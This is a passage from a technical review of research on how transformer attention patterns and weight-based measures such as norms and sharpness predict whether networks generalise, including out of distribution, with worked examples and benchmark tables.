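The concentration of attention does sometimes change just as a network learns something. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints published throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model had to repeat a list of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do it, but every model with at least 160 million weights did. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

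To find out what had changed, they ran the checkpoint from just before the jump, replacing the attention pattern of one head at a time with its pattern from just after the jump. They then picked the 16 heads for which this raised the probability of the correct answer most. Replacing the patterns of all 16 together recovered most of the improvement, even though the earlier model's weights were unchanged. In the repetition task, one of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token that the model should copy.

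The transplant is good evidence that the right attention patterns were the main thing the earlier model lacked. It doesn't show that anyone could have identified the heads in advance, because the researchers chose them by their effect on the answer. They also had to discard many heads that were turning into attention sinks. Attention in those heads was becoming more concentrated too, but not in the interpretable patterns the researchers were looking for.

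In another task, the model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Before the jump, one head attended substantially to "John", the wrong name. Afterwards it put most of its attention on "Mary", the right one. The entropy of its attention would have been the same if it had put that much on "John" instead.

Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 binary digits and produce 16 new ones. Each new digit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input digits was odd or even. The loss fell in sudden steps. At one step, two of the eight attention heads shifted from nearly uniform attention to the correct input digits for a single output, and their entropy dropped sharply. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct digits, the network learned the whole task almost at once.

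Patterns of intermediate sparsity were the hardest to learn. With 32 digits, networks almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one input digit or on all of them. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, similarly found that when sparse attention appears depends on the structure of the task, the architecture and the optimiser, and that repetition in the data makes it appear sooner. A network with sparser attention may therefore simply have had an easier pattern to learn.

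Baherwani and colleagues distinguish this abrupt learning, a sudden fall in training loss, from grokking. They do not test what happens when two rules fit the training data equally well.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) bears a little more directly on generalisation. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues trained small language models on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The models reached 80% accuracy first on pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and only later on other pairs. They also measured attention from the word that differs within a pair to the earlier word that determines its correct form, such as a verb's subject. This attention was concentrated in a small number of heads, so averaging over all heads could easily hide it.

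### How much attention each informative token needs

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, express correct placement as a mathematical condition that every informative token receives at least a minimum share of attention, $\gamma$. They consider a minimal transformer with one attention head, followed by a small feed-forward network. For addition, the input has five tokens: a start marker, $a$, the plus sign, $b$ and the equals sign. The model gives its answer at the equals sign. Only $a$ and $b$ are informative, since the other tokens are the same in every sum.

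The argument that this is necessary has five steps:

1. Take two inputs that differ in a single informative token and have different answers, such as 3 + 5 and 4 + 5.
2. The head passes on a weighted average of value vectors. If the token that differs gets little attention, the two averages are almost the same. The distance between them is at most $(\alpha + \alpha')\Delta$, where $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the attention the token receives in the two inputs, and $\Delta$ is the largest distance between its value vector and the average of the others.
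3. Limited weights restrict how sharply the feed-forward network can respond to a change. Its two outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the averages.
4. To give different answers with some confidence, the outputs must differ by at least a margin $c$.
5. So $L(\alpha + \alpha')\Delta \ge c$, which means that

$$\alpha + \alpha' \;\ge\; \frac{c}{L\Delta} = \gamma$$

With $c = 1$ and $\Delta = 2$, the minimum attention on each informative token is 0.05 when $L = 10$ and 0.25 when $L = 2$. A feed-forward network with smaller weights therefore needs more attention on each of these tokens, so whether a given norm is adequate may depend on the attention pattern, and vice versa.

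The condition does not require sparse attention. Here are three patterns for the five tokens, with a minimum of 0.05:

| Attention pattern | Entropy | Attention on $b$ | Enough on both numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every token | 1.61 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 on $a$, 0.5 on $b$ | 0.69 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.97 on $a$, 0.0075 on each other token | 0.18 | 0.0075 | No |

The sparsest pattern is the only one that fails. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that transformers can solve a bracket task with uniform attention.

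The five steps prove slightly less than the theorem states. They set a minimum for the sum of the attention a token receives across the two inputs, so a token could receive 0.05 in one and nothing in the other. The theorem requires the minimum in every input, and Hidajat and colleagues describe this requirement as a convenient strengthening.

They also state that perfect generalisation requires the norm of the feed-forward network to lie in a limited range. They cite work on grokking for this, including that of Liu and colleagues and of Notsawo and colleagues, rather than deriving it from the task. This requirement is doubtful, given the evidence that networks can generalise while their norm rises or is held well above its usual value. The condition on attention doesn't depend on it, because any trained network has its own finite $L$.

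The converse is that enough attention and a suitable norm guarantee perfect generalisation. This relies heavily on the assumption that, once attention has settled into an adequate pattern, training the feed-forward network will find the solution with the widest margin between answers, and that this solution makes no errors on new data. Hidajat and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this for attention and feed-forward layers that train together.

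The experiments tested the theory on addition modulo 113. In the norm-matched runs, the feed-forward weights were rescaled to a fixed norm after every step. When attention was also forced onto the uninformative tokens, test accuracy stayed at chance. With attention fixed on the numbers being added, $a$ and $b$, but no control of the norm, networks generalised only partly. They generalised perfectly only when the norm was controlled and attention was fixed on $a$ and $b$.

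The failure of the norm-matched runs is not very surprising, because in a one-layer network information about $a$ and $b$ can reach the equals sign only through attention. If none of the attention falls on them, the network receives the same information for every sum and cannot even fit its training data. The result confirms that a suitable norm is not enough, but the case is extreme, since even a network that memorised its training data must have attended to the numbers at least somewhat. The paper also describes the norm control inconsistently, as a rescaling of the feed-forward weights in the main text and as a penalty on the query and key weights in the appendix.

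The theory also offers an explanation for why grokking happens late. Attention improves only while errors on the training data provide a signal. Hidajat and colleagues prove that this signal is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss, so when the loss falls to a hundredth, the limit on the signal falls to a tenth. Once the feed-forward network has memorised the training data, attention hardly changes until weight decay has eroded the memorised solution.

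To bypass the wait, they added a penalty for the distance between the head's attention and an ideal pattern that splits attention evenly between the informative tokens:

$$D = \sum_j \alpha^*_j \ln \frac{\alpha^*_j}{\alpha_j}$$

Here $\alpha^*_j$ is the ideal attention on token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the actual attention. For the three patterns in the table, $D$ is 0.92, 0 and 1.77. Networks trained with the penalty grokked earlier. The time they took was roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength, until that time reached a minimum. In runs without the penalty, test accuracy rose only after most of the fall in $D$ had happened.

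Penalties that only made attention sparser also sped up grokking compared with weight decay alone, but not as much as the penalty that specified where attention should go. Sparsity therefore helps on this task, where only two of the five tokens matter.

To use $D$ as an indicator, an investigator must know which tokens are informative, which requires already knowing a good deal about the correct rule. Even that knowledge may not be enough when the training data is ambiguous. In the question-formation task, both rules pick out the same word in every training question, so a head can attend to that word under either rule.

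### Heads that track nesting

The attention indicators that Li and colleagues tested on their 270 bracket classifiers depend mainly on where attention falls. Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The two rules are:

- Equal-count accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nested accepts it if, in addition, $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$.

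The string "())(" satisfies the equal-count rule but not the nested rule, because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. All 1,000 OOD strings were of this kind, so a model that follows the equal-count rule accepts them all and scores 0%, while one that follows the nested rule rejects them all and scores 100%.

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, with 15 combinations of initial weights and data order for each setting. Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28 scored at least 90%, but only three of those rejected every string. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order sometimes moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

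Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the equal-count rule but two-layer models towards the nested rule. Since weight decay normally lowers the weight norm, a low norm would probably be associated with different rules at different depths.

Li and colleagues looked at attention from the marker at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They call a symbol a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point ($o(j) < c(j)$). A head tracks violations in a string if its attention weights on the violations are either all higher or all lower than its weights on the other symbols.

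For example, the in-distribution string "()))" has violations at its third and fourth symbols. Here are three invented heads, each with the remaining 0.10 of its attention on the markers at the start and end:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ) | Tracks violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o(j) - c(j)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | |
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Yes, attends more to violations |
| Head B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes, attends more to the others |
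| Head C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | No |

All three heads have the same entropy, since they use the same weights in a different order.

A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols. Nearly all such heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other symbols. Among the models with a hierarchical head on in-distribution data, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

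### How well the heads forecast the rule

None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nested rule. For the 180 deeper models, Li and colleagues predicted that a model would reject more than half of the OOD strings if it had at least one hierarchical head on in-distribution data. This held for 96% of the models with such a head. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half the strings had one, so the absence of a hierarchical head is much less informative than its presence. Some of the other 32% may follow the nested rule with nearly uniform attention.

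The researchers calculated these percentages on the same models in which they found the pattern. On models held out from the analysis, rankings based on the heads still separated the two kinds of model well above chance. They kept much of that advantage when predicting results for a combination of depth and weight decay not included in the analysis. This second test covers only six of the nine combinations, because each of the other three contained only one kind of model.

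Comparing models with the same depth and weight decay also suggests that hierarchical heads help predict OOD scores beyond what the training settings predict. Among deeper models, wherever a combination of these settings gave a wide range of OOD scores, the median model without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one.

The second attention indicator combined five statistics of attention in each head, without using the nested rule. The statistics included the attention's average position in the string, its largest weight and the share that falls on the last tenth of the string. A statistical model learned from the training group how these numbers relate to the rule, and it predicted the behaviour of the held-out models about as well as the hierarchical heads did. An investigator could therefore make this kind of prediction without knowing what kind of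 head to look for, but would still need other models whose OOD behaviour is known.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models trained on question formation, all of them perfect on in-distribution examples. They searched the first three of six layers for attention heads that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main-clause auxiliary just before the model writes the question, in at least 80% of in-distribution examples. They found at least one such head in 59 of the models.

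Of the models with this head, 76% used the main-clause rule, and 85% of the models that used the rule had the head. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head used the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head helps predict which rule a model uses, but less than the 76% suggests, because about two-thirds of all the models used the main-clause rule.

On held-out models, the head correctly ranked pairs of models with different rules 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the five general statistics. This is in one way the cleaner test, because the 79 models had the same architecture and training settings and differed essentially only in their random seed, so the settings could not be used to tell them apart.

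It is unclear why this head predicts the rule, since a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also qualify. The result does not seem to depend on the exact cutoffs. Li and colleagues varied the minimum attention from 0.025 to 0.40 and the required share of examples from 50% to 100%, and models with the head always had higher average OOD accuracy than models without it.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

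Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether the heads help carry out the nested rule. They made every head in a bracket classifier attend equally to all the symbols it could see, and left the rest of the network unchanged. If a head's attention pattern supports the nested rule, flattening it should lower OOD accuracy.

Ablation did lower it in models with violation-detecting heads but raised it in models with sign-matching heads, even though both kinds of head were equally strongly associated with the nested rule. The same difference appeared when the researchers flattened one head at a time, and when they replaced each pattern with the head's average pattern instead of a uniform one.

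The two types' behaviour on the OOD strings suggests a reason. Those strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last symbol is never a violation, and a sign-matching head attends to the symbols that are not violations and away from the evidence that the string is badly nested. This would do little harm on in-distribution strings, where every badly nested string also has unequal bracket counts.

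For this result, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the OOD strings. When they sorted them by in-distribution behaviour instead, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy, probably in part because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations on the OOD strings. An investigator with only in-distribution data could therefore use the heads to predict the rule but could not reliably tell which heads support it.

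The effect of ablation on in-distribution accuracy was also a poor guide to its effect on OOD accuracy. Flattening all the attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average but often changed OOD accuracy a great deal, and the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across models. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss of a head on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a head that seems unnecessary in an in-distribution test may still matter on unfamiliar inputs.

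The reversal did not occur in the question-formation models. Flattening the attention of the heads that had predicted the main-clause rule changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left in-distribution accuracy perfect, so these heads did not noticeably help or hinder the rule.

### How a pattern can predict without causing

A head and a rule can occur together because both depend on something else in the network. A head can attend to violations only if an earlier layer has computed whether closing brackets outnumber opening ones at each position, which fits the finding that hierarchical heads never occur in the first layer. That information is also enough for the network to apply the nested rule, whichever part of the network uses it. The equal-count rule requires only the totals at the end of the string. A sign-matching head could therefore be evidence that the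 network tracks nesting, even if the head itself interferes with the answer.

Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or a useful mechanism that malfunctions on out-of-distribution strings. Both explanations are plausible but untested. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without assuming that the hair causes it.

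Forecasts of this kind depend on a population of similar models. An investigator with a single bracket classifier could find a sign-matching head in it and guess that the model tracks nesting, but would need the other models to learn how often such a guess is right. The link between having this head and tracking nesting may also disappear in models trained on different data or with a different architecture.

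Encouraging sign-matching heads during training to get the nested rule would be a mistake, because it might make the model less likely to apply that rule. The usual forecast from the heads would then be wrong, because they would not have arisen in the usual way.

Causal evidence may still help with prediction in other settings. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which features that played a causal role on familiar data predicted errors on new data better than features that did not.

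### Leftovers from earlier in training

On the OOD strings, 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay followed neither rule. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket. In-distribution, this shortcut would have scored about 75%, because it accepts every correct string but also about half of the incorrect ones. These models scored at least 99% in-distribution, so they could not have been using it there.

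Li and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that a network needs early in training but not later. On their account, the network learns to suppress the shortcut on familiar strings but fails to do so on unfamiliar ones. Many other one-layer models appeared to use the shortcut for a time before they settled on the equal-count rule. None of the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up with the shortcut, which fits earlier suggestions that weight decay removes circuits a network no longer needs.

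The evidence for the circuit is behavioural, because the researchers did not isolate the weights responsible. Accuracy near 55% is not enough to identify the shortcut, because deeper models also passed through that range during training without using the first symbol. The researchers found this by checking individual answers at saved checkpoints.

Sign-matching heads do not seem to be leftovers of this kind, because they were more common in models trained with weight decay. But the shortcut is a problem for any forecast based on in-distribution data. If a network suppresses a mechanism on all familiar inputs, its activity on those inputs may give little sign of what will happen when the suppression fails.

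### Why placement can work where sparsity failed

Murty and colleagues found that attention sparsity rose in every network, whichever rule it later followed. Several later results help explain this by showing that a head's attention may become more concentrated because it falls on the token relevant to a rule, because the head has become a sink, or because growing weights have sharpened its scores. Entropy also doesn't measure where the attention falls.

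Averaging entropy across heads makes the problem worse. Suppose a bracket classifier has three layers with four heads each. If one head learns to track nesting and its entropy falls by 1.2, the average across all 12 heads falls by only 0.1, and an unrelated change in the other heads could easily cancel that out. Li and colleagues needed only one head that met their criterion, so the remaining heads could not dilute the result.

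Apart from their indicators, the two studies also differ in what they compared. Murty and colleagues compared average results at different depths, while Li and colleagues forecast the behaviour of individual models, many of them with the same depth. The held-out comparison on the bracket task did not include mean entropy by itself. It included each head's largest attention weight, a measure of concentration, but only in combination with the four other statistics, so its separate contribution is unknown. Li and colleagues have released all 270 bracket classifiers, so anyone could test how well sparsity alone forecasts the rule.

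## Benchmarks that compare many measures across many networks

Li and colleagues tested their attention indicators on a population of similar models. Researchers have tested weight norms in a similar way, but on a larger scale and against dozens of other measures. They train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings, compute every measure for each network, and check which measures rank the networks correctly. The early benchmarks ranked networks by their generalisation gap on data similar to the training data. A 2026 benchmark also ranks them by how much accuracy they lose on distorted images, which comes closer to testing out-of-distribution behaviour.

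### How to score a ranking

A generalisation measure should be higher for networks with larger gaps. To test this, an investigator takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of pairs. For $n$ networks with measures $\mu_i$ and gaps $g_i$,

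$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i-g_j)$$

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Here are four invented networks that differ in depth and weight decay:

| Network | Layers | Weight decay | Weight norm | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | weak | 12 | 8 |
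| B | 2 | strong | 10 | 9 |
| C | 8 | weak | 20 | 14 |
| D | 8 | strong | 18 | 15 |

The norm and the gap order four of the six pairs the same way (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) and the other two in opposite ways (A and B, C and D), so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. This makes the norm look moderately useful, but all of the agreement comes from depth. The deep networks have both larger norms and larger gaps, and depth alone would have predicted the gaps at least as well.

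*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score, $\Psi$, that computes $\tau$ only within groups of networks that differ in a single setting, averages the results for each setting, and then averages over the settings. In the example, changing only the depth gives the pairs A–C and B–D, which both agree, for a score of 1. Changing only the weight decay gives A–B and C–D, which both disagree, for a score of −1. The average is $\Psi = 0$. In the paper's experiments, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and at random for every other setting would have had a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

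A high $\Psi$ still does not prove that a measure adds information beyond the known training settings, because a weight norm may score well when weight decay varies merely by reflecting how much weight decay was used.

### The first large benchmark

Jiang and colleagues examined about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied seven settings, with three values each, and trained one network for every combination: depth, width, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, batch size (the number of examples per training step) and dropout (the share of neurons that training switches off at random). They stopped training each network at about the same low training loss so that differences in loss would not help to predict the generalisation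 gap.

| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound based on the spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The weight norm was close to useless overall. Its $\Psi$ of 0.052 is the average of seven scores, some positive and some negative, which largely cancelled out. It scored 0.330 when only the depth changed and −0.516 when only the dropout changed. More dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, and in these networks it went along with larger norms.

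The two negative rows are more surprising, because under the theory behind these measures, networks with higher values should generalise worse. An investigator could in principle still use a measure with a strong negative correlation in reverse, but there would be no theoretical reason to expect the reversed relationship to hold for other networks.

The path norm, also a norm of the weights, did much better than the L2 norm. It multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the products, so it is unaffected by some changes to the weights that leave the function the same. In the two-weight network described earlier, the weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) have very different L2 norms, but both have a product of 6. The L2 norm may therefore have scored poorly partly because such rescaling changes it.

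The sharpness measure in the table depends on how far the weights can move, relative to their own size, before training error exceeds 10%. A network that tolerates only small changes counts as sharp. The measure's $\Psi$ of 0.516 was slightly higher than the 0.487 that Jiang and colleagues got when they added random errors of about two percentage points to the networks' true generalisation gaps and ranked the networks by the results.

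The researchers also tested how much each measure helps identify which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when up to two of the networks' settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight norm scored 0.004 and the sharpness measure 0.054. Even the true gap, with random errors of about five percentage points added, scored only 0.050, so low scores are normal on this test, but the weight norm's score is still very low by comparison.

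### Averages can hide reversals

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a good theory of generalisation should make reasonable predictions in every setting it is meant to cover. They objected to averaging a measure's results across settings because the average can hide settings in which the measure ranks networks the wrong way round.

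Dziugaite and colleagues used the sign-error, the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the generalisation gap rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, it equals $(1-\tau)/2$. In the four-network example, the norm ranks every pair correctly when depth changes, for a sign-error of 0, and every pair incorrectly when weight decay changes, for a sign-error of 1. The average of 0.5 hides this difference and is the same as flipping a coin would give. They judged each measure by its worst sign-error instead of its average.

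The study compared two versions of a network that differed in one setting, such as a depth of 3 or 4 layers. It used ten random seeds for each version, which gave 100 pairs per comparison and over 1.6 million evaluations in total. It left out pairs whose generalisation gaps were too similar to tell apart reliably, which removed all but 328 of the 4,000 comparisons in which only the width changed.

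Each of the 24 measures tested was wrong for all the seeds in at least one comparison. Changes in depth were especially difficult, and many measures failed in most of those comparisons. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, although some norm-based bounds rose with more data even as the generalisation gap shrank. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed.

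Rejecting a measure for practical use because of one failure among many comparisons is harsh, since someone choosing between networks could accept a measure that is right nine times out of ten. But the failures occurred in particular comparisons and affected every seed, so training more networks in the same way would not average them out. Gastpar and colleagues later proved that no such measure can be accurate in every case, so a better formula alone is unlikely to prevent such failures.

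Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain why a norm can predict generalisation under some conditions but not others. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary. It chooses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The norm of these weights is 1 divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, so a distance of 2 gives a norm of 0.5 and a distance of 0.1 gives a norm of 10. A small norm therefore indicates that the classes are far apart, which makes errors on new examples less likely. But doubling all the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any of the answers, so the norm is informative only when the training procedure makes it depend on the data.

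### From clean images to distorted ones

Both benchmarks measured generalisation on new images from the same source as the training data. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on distorted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, which keep the same objects and labels. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images, and CIFAR-10-P contains sequences of slightly perturbed versions of each image. The main correlation analysis used CIFAR-10-P sequences of 31 frames with random noise.

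They trained 12,975 networks of three types: a simple three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), and a design called Network in Network. They computed 40 measures from the clean training data alone and tried to predict each network's gap, defined as its training accuracy minus its accuracy on distorted images. A network that gets 100% of its training images and 70% of the distorted ones right has a gap of 30 percentage points.

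Here are the average $\Psi$ scores over the three types of network for several norm-based measures, with three other measures for comparison:

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.030 | −0.041 | −0.072 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.130 | 0.001 | −0.056 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.060 | −0.077 | −0.116 |
| Sum of log layer norms | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 |
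| Weight norm divided by margin | 0.001 | −0.027 | −0.024 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | −0.027 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |
| Sharpness times distance from starting weights | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Input gradient | −0.032 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The weight norm was nearly uninformative on clean images, and its score was slightly negative on distorted ones. The sum of log layer norms was the best norm-based measure on clean images but lost its advantage on distorted ones. Nakai and colleagues call this sum a path norm, but it differs from the path norm that is unchanged by rescaling between layers, so its failure is not evidence against that measure.

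Unlike the plain norm, the Fisher–Rao norm weights the network's parameters by how strongly the predictions respond to them, so it combines size with sensitivity. This may explain why its scores are closer to those of the sharpness measures than to those of the plain norm.

The input gradient measures how much the loss changes when the pixels change slightly. It did not help predict generalisation on clean images but was among the better measures on distorted ones, which makes sense because adding noise to an image changes its pixels. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that a measure designed around the demands of a nested-bracket task tracked performance on longer strings. The image result suggests that the input gradient may not help with a different kind of shift, such as a reordered sentence.

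Several measures of calibration, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, also did better on distorted images than on clean ones. This advantage came mostly from Network in Network, where their average score on distorted images was 0.355, compared with 0.092 in the ResNet and 0.044 in the simple network.

The average for the weight norm also hides differences between network types. On corrupted images, the norm scored −0.199 in Network in Network, 0.078 in the ResNet and almost zero in the simple network. A larger norm went with a smaller gap in Network in Network, but predicting the same for the ResNet would have been wrong.

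### When weight decay reverses the ranking

The reversal was even clearer when only the weight decay changed. On clean images, the weight norm scored 0.295, so networks with smaller norms tended to have smaller gaps, as theory would suggest. The score was −0.182 on corrupted images and −0.187 on perturbed ones. It changed from positive to negative in all three types of network, though in the simple one it was only −0.027 on corrupted images.

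Low training accuracy could produce a small gap, but it may not explain the reversal. Nakai and colleagues also give results for a second target that does not include training accuracy, the drop in accuracy from clean test images to distorted ones. When only the weight decay changed, the weight norm scored −0.294 on this target for corrupted images and −0.364 for perturbed ones. Stronger decay normally makes weights smaller, so it seems to have reduced the ordinary generalisation gap while making the networks more vulnerable to distortion.

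Anyone using the norm as an indicator would have chosen the networks with smaller norms. Those networks would also have looked better on an ordinary test, even though they lost more accuracy on distorted images.

Results for learning rate differ between studies. In Dziugaite and colleagues' study, norm-based measures performed best when only the learning rate changed. When only the learning rate changed in Nakai and colleagues' networks, the weight norm scored −0.114 on clean images, −0.099 on corrupted ones and −0.213 on perturbed ones. The two studies used different networks and training settings, which may be enough to explain the difference. For Network in Network, Nakai and colleagues found that many measures ranked pairs with different learning rates no better than chance, and some did worse. A wider range of measures worked for pairs with different weight decay.

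### Using a measure to choose a network

A rank correlation counts mistakes throughout the ranking, but a developer usually wants to choose one good network. Nakai and colleagues therefore let each measure pick a network from a set of candidates and calculated its normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{gap of the chosen network} - \text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap} - \text{smallest gap}}$$

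The best choice has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Suppose the candidates have gaps of 20, 25, 30 and 40 percentage points. Choosing the second gives a regret of $(25-20)/(40-20) = 0.25$, and choosing at random gives 0.44 on average.

The main analysis used 26 sets of candidates, each with one type of network and one kind of distortion. It included only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

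| Rule for choosing | Average regret | Choice among the best 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness times distance from starting weights | 0.132 | 58% |
| Lowest input gradient | 0.135 | 65% |
| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 | 62% |
| Highest accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 58% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 20% |
| Lowest loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 23% |
| Smallest weight norm | 0.581 | not given |
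| Smallest distance from starting weights | 0.753 | not given |

The weight norm tied for 35th among the 40 measures. Choosing the network with the smallest norm was worse than choosing at random, both on corrupted images (0.538 against 0.425) and on perturbed ones (0.624 against 0.363). When Nakai and colleagues separated the corrupted images by severity, choosing by the norm did better than choosing at random only at the highest of the five levels, which had just four sets of candidates.

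The best measure was sharpness multiplied by the distance from the starting weights. Sharpness alone did almost as well, while distance alone did worst of all the measures, so sharpness probably accounts for most of the combined measure's success.

It is less clear that sharpness gives a developer much information beyond ordinary validation. The combined measure had a lower average regret than clean validation accuracy, but the 95% intervals overlap considerably (0.084 to 0.188 and 0.111 to 0.255). They were also calculated as if the sets of candidates were independent, although some sets contain the same networks. Both rules chose a network from the best fifth equally often. On corrupted images alone, their regrets were nearly equal, at 0.160 and 0.170. Sharpness had a larger advantage on perturbed images, at 0.104 against 0.186. Nakai and colleagues did not test whether combining sharpness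 with validation accuracy works better than using either alone.

The study also tested whether experience with one kind of distortion helps with another. Choosing networks for perturbed images with the measure that had worked best on corrupted images, judged using the correct labels, gave an average regret of 0.196. Choosing the measure by its results on clean images gave a lower regret of 0.159, so information about the first distortion did not help. It did not help in the other direction either, where the regrets were 0.274 and 0.207. Both distortions were random noise in this experiment, so one might have expected the information to transfer easily. The differences are uncertain because there were only ten sets of candidates.

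### A small gap or high accuracy

Choosing a network by its gap can be misleading, because an inaccurate network can have a small gap. A network that classifies 60% of the training images and 50% of the distorted images correctly has a gap of 10 points. One that classifies 100% and 70% correctly has a gap of 30 points but is more accurate on both. Nakai and colleagues therefore warn that choosing for a small gap is generally different from choosing for high accuracy on distorted images.

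The restriction on training loss makes this less of a problem in the main analysis. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total loss. A network with an average loss of 0.01 must therefore have a training accuracy of at least about 98.6%. Since all the candidates meet this bound, larger differences in their gaps must come mostly from differences in accuracy on the distorted images. Among networks that fitted their training data well, choosing the smallest norm probably gave a less accurate network than choosing at random.

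Without the restriction, the weight norm looks much better, as its regret falls to 0.328, compared with 0.478 for random choice and 0.300 for clean validation accuracy. A likely reason is that the candidates then include networks that have learned little. These may have small weights, and their low training accuracy gives them small gaps. If so, choosing by norm favours undertrained networks, which could be found directly from their training accuracy. Nakai and colleagues did not fix the threshold of 0.01 in advance, but thresholds of 0.005 and 0.02 left their main comparisons between groups of measures largely unchanged.

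The score for sharpness also depends on the target. In the ResNets, its $\Psi$ was 0.187 for the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. For the drop from clean to corrupted test accuracy, its $\Psi$ was slightly negative (−0.060) and its overall $\tau$ was −0.334. The distance from the starting weights, which was the worst measure for choosing a network, was the best predictor of this drop in the ResNets, with a $\Psi$ of 0.270 and a $\tau$ of 0.592. In the other two types of network, its $\Psi$ was close to zero or slightly negative. With 40 measures, three types of network and several targets, some measure will do well in at least one comparison, so this result would need confirming on new networks before anyone relied on it.

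### Larger models and other kinds of shift

Nakai and colleagues tested small image classifiers on artificial distortions, and they note that their results may not hold for transformers, larger data sets or natural changes in the data. Noise makes the evidence in an image harder to read, so a network could follow the right rule for recognising cats and still fail because the picture is too noisy. In the question-formation task, by contrast, an early relative clause reveals which of two rules a network has learned.

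The same method would still suit the question-formation networks. They all have perfect in-distribution accuracy, so ranking them by out-of-distribution gap would be the same as ranking them by out-of-distribution accuracy.

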